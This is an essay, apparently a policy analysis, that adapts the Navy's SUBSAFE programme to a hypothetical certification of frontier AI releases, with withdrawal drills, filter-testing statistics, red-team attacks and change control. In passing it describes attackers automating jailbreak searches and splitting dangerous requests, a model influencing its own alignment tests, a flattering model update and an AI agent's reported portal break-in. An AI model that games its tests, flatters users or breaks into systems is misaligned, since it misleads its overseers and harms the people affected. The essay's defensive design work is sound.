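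A fixed review also reduces a company's lead by less than it may seem. If every model comes out 30 days later, the company stays 30 days behind its old schedule and doesn't fall further behind with each release, provided that staff can keep working with the model during the review. According to Fortune, reviewers under the government's framework would reportedly hold submitted models in high-security environments and limit employees' access to them. If a company depends on its newest model to build the next one, those limits could add a further delay to each release. A reviewer could avoid most of this delay by testing a sealed copy while staff used another under supervision.

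Countries could also agree on common rules. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 10 November 2026), a diplomatic statement, governments acknowledged that frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact", but this is far short of agreeing to refuse the same models.

### The Navy as sole customer

The Navy is the only buyer of American nuclear submarines, so it can write its requirements into the contract, put its staff in the shipyard, demand the records and refuse to accept the boat. It did not need a new law to impose SUBSAFE in 1963.

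An AI regulator would need a law to get each of these powers, and companies could challenge its decisions in court. Congress could still side against the regulator. Customers wouldn't put much pressure on a developer either, since most of them can't judge a safety report and want the new model now.

The Navy also has better reasons to decide well because it is the customer. If it certifies an unsafe submarine, its own sailors may die, and if it holds back a safe one, it has one fewer submarine at sea. An AI regulator would take much of the blame for a disaster but lose little by keeping a useful model from the public, so it might refuse too often. It might instead approve too easily under pressure from companies and politicians.

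The government could use its own purchases to encourage audits without making them a condition of release. Cloud companies already need a security authorisation, under a programme called FedRAMP, before most federal agencies can use their services. A similar rule could require agencies to buy only AI models that had passed an independent audit against published requirements. A developer could still release an unaudited model to everyone else, but it would lose the federal business.

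Buying models would also give the government an interest in approving them. Its security agencies already want early access to the models with the strongest cyber abilities, and an agency that urgently needs a model is a poor judge of whether it is ready. The Navy likewise needed Scorpion urgently when it approved the submarine's shortened overhaul.

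## A worked design for certifying a model release

Suppose a developer wants to release a new frontier model to the public in March 2027. People will use it through the company's app, its API, and a cloud company that resells access. The model has enough biological knowledge that the developer's safety framework calls for extra safeguards. How would a certifier following the Navy's approach handle this release?

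The scheme below is hypothetical and illustrates one way to certify a model release. No company or government uses it, and its limits, sample sizes and costs are assumptions. The certifier could be a regulator, a licensed private body or an auditor, but it must have the power to refuse the release.

### A narrow boundary

SUBSAFE covers keeping water out of a submarine and getting it back to the surface, and the scheme has matching requirements for prevention and recovery. For prevention, the developer's safeguards must stop a defined class of dangerous requests. For recovery, the developer must be able to withdraw or restrict the model within a set time. The developer needs both because no safeguard stops every dangerous request, and withdrawing the model can't undo help that a user has already received.

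An outsider can measure both without understanding how the model works. The model's honesty and obedience stay outside the boundary, because nobody has published a pass mark for alignment tests and a model can influence its own results. This omission is serious because alignment has no safety programme as mature as Naval Reactors, whose strictness allowed the Navy to leave reactors out of SUBSAFE. The certificate should list its exclusions on the first page.

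The class of dangerous requests also has to be narrow, because experts could disagree about whether an answer "could help with a biological weapon". The scheme covers only requests for help in getting a DNA sequence from a published list of dangerous pathogens past a DNA company's order screening. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra on similar requests. A trained grader can usually tell whether a request belongs to this class and whether the answer helped. Because the class is so narrow, the certificate gives no assurance about any other route to a weapon.

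Salvador's *Certified Safe* proposes the same idea with a longer list of requirements. While a model is in training, the regulator would write the list and the developer would plan an experiment to test each requirement. Certifying only two requirements avoids the difficulty of writing a complete list, but it guarantees much less. The certifier can add requirements as testing improves.

In the table, the release manager does the programme manager's job, and the technical authority is an engineer who works for the developer but is not responsible for the launch date. A file's digital fingerprint changes if anyone alters the file.

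| | Recovery | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | No outside user can get an answer 30 minutes after an order to withdraw the model; within an hour, the developer can reopen it to a named list of customers | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 requests in the class get usable help |
| Evidence | Logs of three unannounced drills, and the tester's own record of the last answer | Requests, answers, grades and fingerprints for a million trials; a report from people paid to beat the safeguards |
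| Who measures | An outside tester with ordinary accounts | An outside tester with secret requests; a second team regrades a sample |
| Who signs | The engineer who runs the service, the tester and the release manager | The engineer in charge of the safeguards, the tester and the release manager |
| Who can stop the release | The release manager, the technical authority or the certifier | The same three |
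| What ends the certificate | A failed drill, a new route to the model that nobody has drilled, or six months | Any change to a fingerprint, a method that reliably beats the safeguards, or six months |

The design uses an outside tester because a seller who tests its own product can falsify the results for decades, as happened with the steel tests in Tacoma. The certification boundary includes the model's files, the filters, the system that suspends accounts, the controls that cut off access, and the logs.

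### Timing a withdrawal

*Certified Safe* recounts the case of Elixir Sulfanilamide, a 1937 American medicine that contained a poison used as antifreeze. The Food and Drug Administration sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect it, but more than 100 people died before they recovered the last of it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can recall it with a few commands, provided those commands work.

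Recalling an AI model can take time. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had become excessively flattering. OpenAI says the full rollback took about 24 hours, partly because engineers were trying to keep the service stable. Replacing a model takes longer than switching it off, so the scheme requires the developer to cut access first and offer a replacement later.

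A drill would go like this:

1. The tester opens ordinary accounts on the app, the interface and the cloud reseller, and starts some long tasks.
2. At a random time, which could be a Sunday night, the certifier orders the person on duty to withdraw the model.
3. The accounts keep sending requests, and the tester records the last answer on each route. The slowest route sets the result.
4. The developer reopens the model to the named customers, and the tester checks that everyone else is still locked out.

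Before the release, the developer can run the drill on its full production equipment without disturbing anyone, much as the Navy tests a submarine in a sea trial. After the release, it can move customers to the previous certified model while the drill runs. Doing so also shows whether the developer has kept that model ready.

"The last answer came 22 minutes after the order" is good objective quality evidence (OQE) because anyone with the logs can check it and another tester can repeat the drill. It doesn't prove that a withdrawal will always work. If the drills are the only evidence, then even after twelve successful ones, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of failure is about 22 per cent. But the controls are ordinary software, so engineers can also read the code to find out why a drill succeeded.

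A bigger weakness of the drill is that timing starts when the order is given, which leaves out the time staff take to notice a problem. Suppose someone publishes a way past the filters and people use it 1,000 times an hour. If staff take six hours to notice and 30 minutes to cut access, the model gives dangerous help about 6,500 times. Halving the withdrawal time would prevent 250 of those cases, while halving the detection time would prevent 3,000. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record its agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal.

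One of the three drills should therefore start earlier. A manager switches off the filters on one test account without telling the monitoring staff, and the tester sends dangerous requests from it. The clock runs until somebody on duty restricts the account.

A developer that publishes a model's files for anyone to download can't meet the recovery requirement, because it can't delete other people's copies. If the law made the certificate compulsory, the scheme would effectively ban these open-weight models. Their supporters could fairly object that many are too weak to be dangerous, and the certifier could exempt those. Refusing to certify a model strong enough to need safeguards seems right, since nobody could recall it if the safeguards failed.

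### A million dangerous requests

A filter has to work on requests nobody has sent yet, so no single drill can verify it. Testers can only try a large sample of requests and estimate how the filter will handle the rest.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) calls this the Rule of Three and describes it as very accurate for large n.

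Doctors use the same rule. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications. A surgeon with 100 trouble-free operations can't rule out a complication rate of 3 per cent.

The tester needs about 300,000 trials without a failure to support a limit of 1 failure in 100,000. A filter at that limit would still let through about 100 of every ten million requests of this kind. That might be tolerable if nearly all of the 100 came from curious students, but nobody could be sure that they did. To reduce the expected number to one, the developer would need a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, and the tester would need 30 million trials without a failure to support it.

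A test that allows no failures also rejects many good filters. A filter that fails once in a million requests is ten times better than the requirement, yet it has about a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 300,000 trials. A longer test can allow a few failures and still support the same limit with 95 per cent confidence.

| Trials | Failures allowed | Chance that a filter failing once in a million passes |
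|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 0 | 74% |
| 630,000 | 2 | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 4 | 99.6% |

The scheme uses the million-trial version. The certifier has to fix the number of trials in advance and count every run. A filter exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing the shortest test, but a developer who ran that test 14 times and reported only the best result would have about an even chance of reporting a pass.

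The trials also have to be independent, and nobody can write a million unrelated requests by hand. Testers would probably write a few thousand and have a model reword them. If all the rewordings of a request succeed or fail together, 300 originals with 1,000 versions each count as only 300 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 1 per cent, a thousand times higher than if all 300,000 trials were independent. Testers should therefore publish the number of originals and how the failures cluster.

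Grading a million answers at a minute each would take one person about nine working years, so a program would do most of the grading. If the program catches only half of the failures, the true upper bound is twice the calculated one. The tester can measure the share it catches by mixing in answers that experts have already judged dangerous, much as a shipyard checks a gauge against a known pressure.

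SUBSAFE rejects calculated probabilities, so the certificate should record facts that another team can check, such as "On 10 March this version gave usable help on 2 of 1,000,000 requests from this set." A prediction such as "This model will fail fewer than 1 in 100,000 times in use" belongs in the developer's safety case, where reviewers can challenge it.

### Attackers who learn

The prediction is weak because the 3/n calculation assumes that future requests will resemble the test requests. Attackers violate that assumption because they look for a model's weakest point and keep going back to it, whereas the sea at a given depth presses equally on every weld.

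The tester's calculation also applies to an attacker. If the failure rate is 1 in 100,000, an attacker who automates 300,000 different attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. He can then reuse the method that worked or post it online. If 10,000 of the next ten million requests use that method and it always works, failures rise from about 100 to about 10,100, even though the model and the filter have not changed.

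This is why the boundary includes the system that suspends accounts. If the developer suspends an account after ten blocked requests, the attacker needs 30,000 accounts to run the same search. He may get around this too, for instance by practising on a similar model he can run at home.

This is also why the evidence for prevention includes a report from people paid to beat the safeguards. Ten skilled people would spend two weeks trying, with a full description of the filters and a bonus for success. Their failure would show that a known amount of effort was not enough, though it wouldn't give a failure rate. A reader could compare that effort with what a real attacker might spend. If they succeed, the developer has to fix the fault, and new people should join the second attempt so that the test covers more than the repair.

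The way people use a model can change even without attackers. Suppose the tester sent single requests in ten languages, and six months later a popular laboratory program starts running long automated sessions with the model. A dangerous request might then arrive in twenty pieces, each harmless by itself. The developer could learn very little about that from the million trials. Each month the developer should compare the test set with a sample of live requests that its monitors have flagged, and tell the certifier if the two no longer look alike.

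### Changes that reopen certification

Leveson says the general duties of managers who run dangerous systems include evaluating how every change affects safety and auditing for unplanned changes. New jailbreaks and new user habits are unplanned changes. Planned changes are easier to control because the developer makes them.

The main existing rules for planned changes to a frontier model are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A company that signs the Code agrees to update its report on a model when something has materially undermined its reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. Examples include further training, new tools, more computing power per answer, changes in how the model is used, and serious incidents or near misses. Before selling a model it has deliberately changed, the company must finish a full risk assessment, though it can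 reuse the parts of earlier assessments that still apply. This requirement is close to SUBSAFE's re-entry control. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code's safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices".

The Code is looser than SUBSAFE on two points. The company itself judges whether a change is material. It may also deliver its report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim one and the EU's AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith. Under SUBSAFE, a Navy yard can't close a re-entry until reviewers have verified the paperwork.

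Ordinary businesses face similar rules for AI in their own systems. HITRUST, which certifies organisations' information security, suggests auditors check that staff document, test and approve all changes to AI models before using them. One measure it suggests is the percentage of models that staff have changed without documentation.

Customers often can't tell whether a model has changed. According to ArkForge's *Silent Model Updates Are Breaking Your EU AI Act Risk Assessment*, Anthropic's dated model names come closest to identifying a fixed version, while OpenAI's name "gpt-4-turbo" has referred to at least three internal versions. ArkForge has an interest in the problem because it sells a service that records evidence about AI systems, but its main complaint is sound, since customers who see a model's name must still trust the seller about which version is running.

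In this design, the certificate lists the fingerprints of the model's files, the filters and their settings. A change to any of them reopens certification, so nobody has to decide whether a change is material. The kind of change determines the amount of retesting. The certifier's staff can read the fingerprints directly from the production servers at any time.

| Change | Recovery | Prevention | Likely delay |
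|---|---|---|---|
| Further training, however slight | One drill | Everything again, with new attackers | 2 to 3 weeks |
| New tool, such as web browsing or laboratory software | One drill with the tool in use | A million trials with the tool on; attackers concentrate on it | 1 week |
| More computing power per answer | None | A million trials | 1 or 2 days |
| Altered filter | None | A million trials; attackers only if the design is new | 1 day |
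| Wider access | One drill on each new route | New requests in the new users' languages and typical settings | 2 or 3 days |
| Six months without a change | One drill | Everything again, with fresh requests | None, if staff start early |

The strictest row covers further training, because nobody can be sure which earlier results still hold afterward. The refusals that SecureBio found missing from GPT-6.2 Astra are an example. A developer that likes to retrain its model every week would dislike this rule, and would probably save up its changes and release them together, as the Navy saves work for an overhaul.

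Wider access may increase risk even if the model stays the same. Ten times as many users may send ten times as many dangerous requests, which at an unchanged failure rate means ten times as many failures. The developer's withdrawal commands may also not reach a reseller's customers if nobody has rehearsed a withdrawal through the reseller.

The rules need an exception for emergencies. If a jailbreak appears on a Saturday, the developer shouldn't have to leave it unfixed until a retest on Monday. The scheme lets the developer tighten a filter or restrict access at once, provided a named engineer signs for the change and the million trials follow within two days. The retest is still necessary because a filter changed to catch a new jailbreak may start missing an old one. The exception doesn't cover retraining the model, which could change almost any part of its behavior.

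### Cost and pace

A submarine takes about five years to build. In that time, OpenAI would release 24 models at its autumn pace of one every 75 days. The Navy's last steps alone, from the fast cruise to delivery, typically take longer than 75 days. In 2011, Leveson was already worried that new technology reached the market in two to three years, leaving too little time for careful testing.

Software has an advantage over steel because every copy of a file is identical, whereas a shipyard has to inspect each weld separately. At five seconds each, a million trials would take 58 days one after another, but a thousand copies of the model could finish them in under an hour and a half. A fingerprint of the files then shows that the result applies to every server running them.

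People are the slower and more expensive part. A rough estimate for one full certification, again with invented figures, is:

| Task | Staff-days |
|---|---|
| Ten people trying to beat the safeguards for two weeks | 100 |
| Writing and checking new requests | 80 |
| Running the trials, grading and regrading | 40 |
| Checking records and fingerprints | 25 |
| Certification meeting and signatures | 15 |
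| Recovery drills | 10 |
| Total | 270 |

That comes to about $640,000, at $2,000 a day plus ten cents for each of a million trials. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training each of the most capable models of 2024 at over $100 million, so certification would add well under 1 per cent to that cost.

Changes between releases add to the cost. Suppose that in a year the developer releases five models, adds ten tools (40 staff-days each), changes its filters 50 times (three days each) and widens access six times (ten days each). The total is 1,960 staff-days, or about nine people working full time. Including computing, the year costs about $6 million, assuming that a filter costs a tenth as much to run as the model. Even if the true figure is five times that, a company of this size could easily pay it.

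Finding the people would be harder. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of that part of the EU Code said they had assumed 5 to 15 companies would fall under its strictest duties. They also wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff for all its work. Fifteen companies would need about 135 people, both employees and outsiders, for these two requirements alone. Few people are good at both biology and breaking AI safeguards, and the developers would compete to hire them.

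The certifier's job is so narrow that it doesn't need as long as Congress has given the Food and Drug Administration to review new drugs. According to *Certified Safe*, Congress gave the agency 60 days to reject a new drug in a 1938 law and extended that to 180 days in 1962. A 60-day review would take up four-fifths of the time between OpenAI's two releases, and a 180-day review would last more than twice as long as that interval. People who think that AI is advancing too fast might welcome such a delay.

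SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that a few weeks is realistic. Its team took 18 days from first access to final report, including the time OpenAI needed to fix a fault the team had found. The difficulty is that the developer has to stop changing the model while others test it. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November and launched the model on 17 November. If it did no more training after 6 November, two to three weeks of retesting from that date would have delayed the launch by three to ten days.
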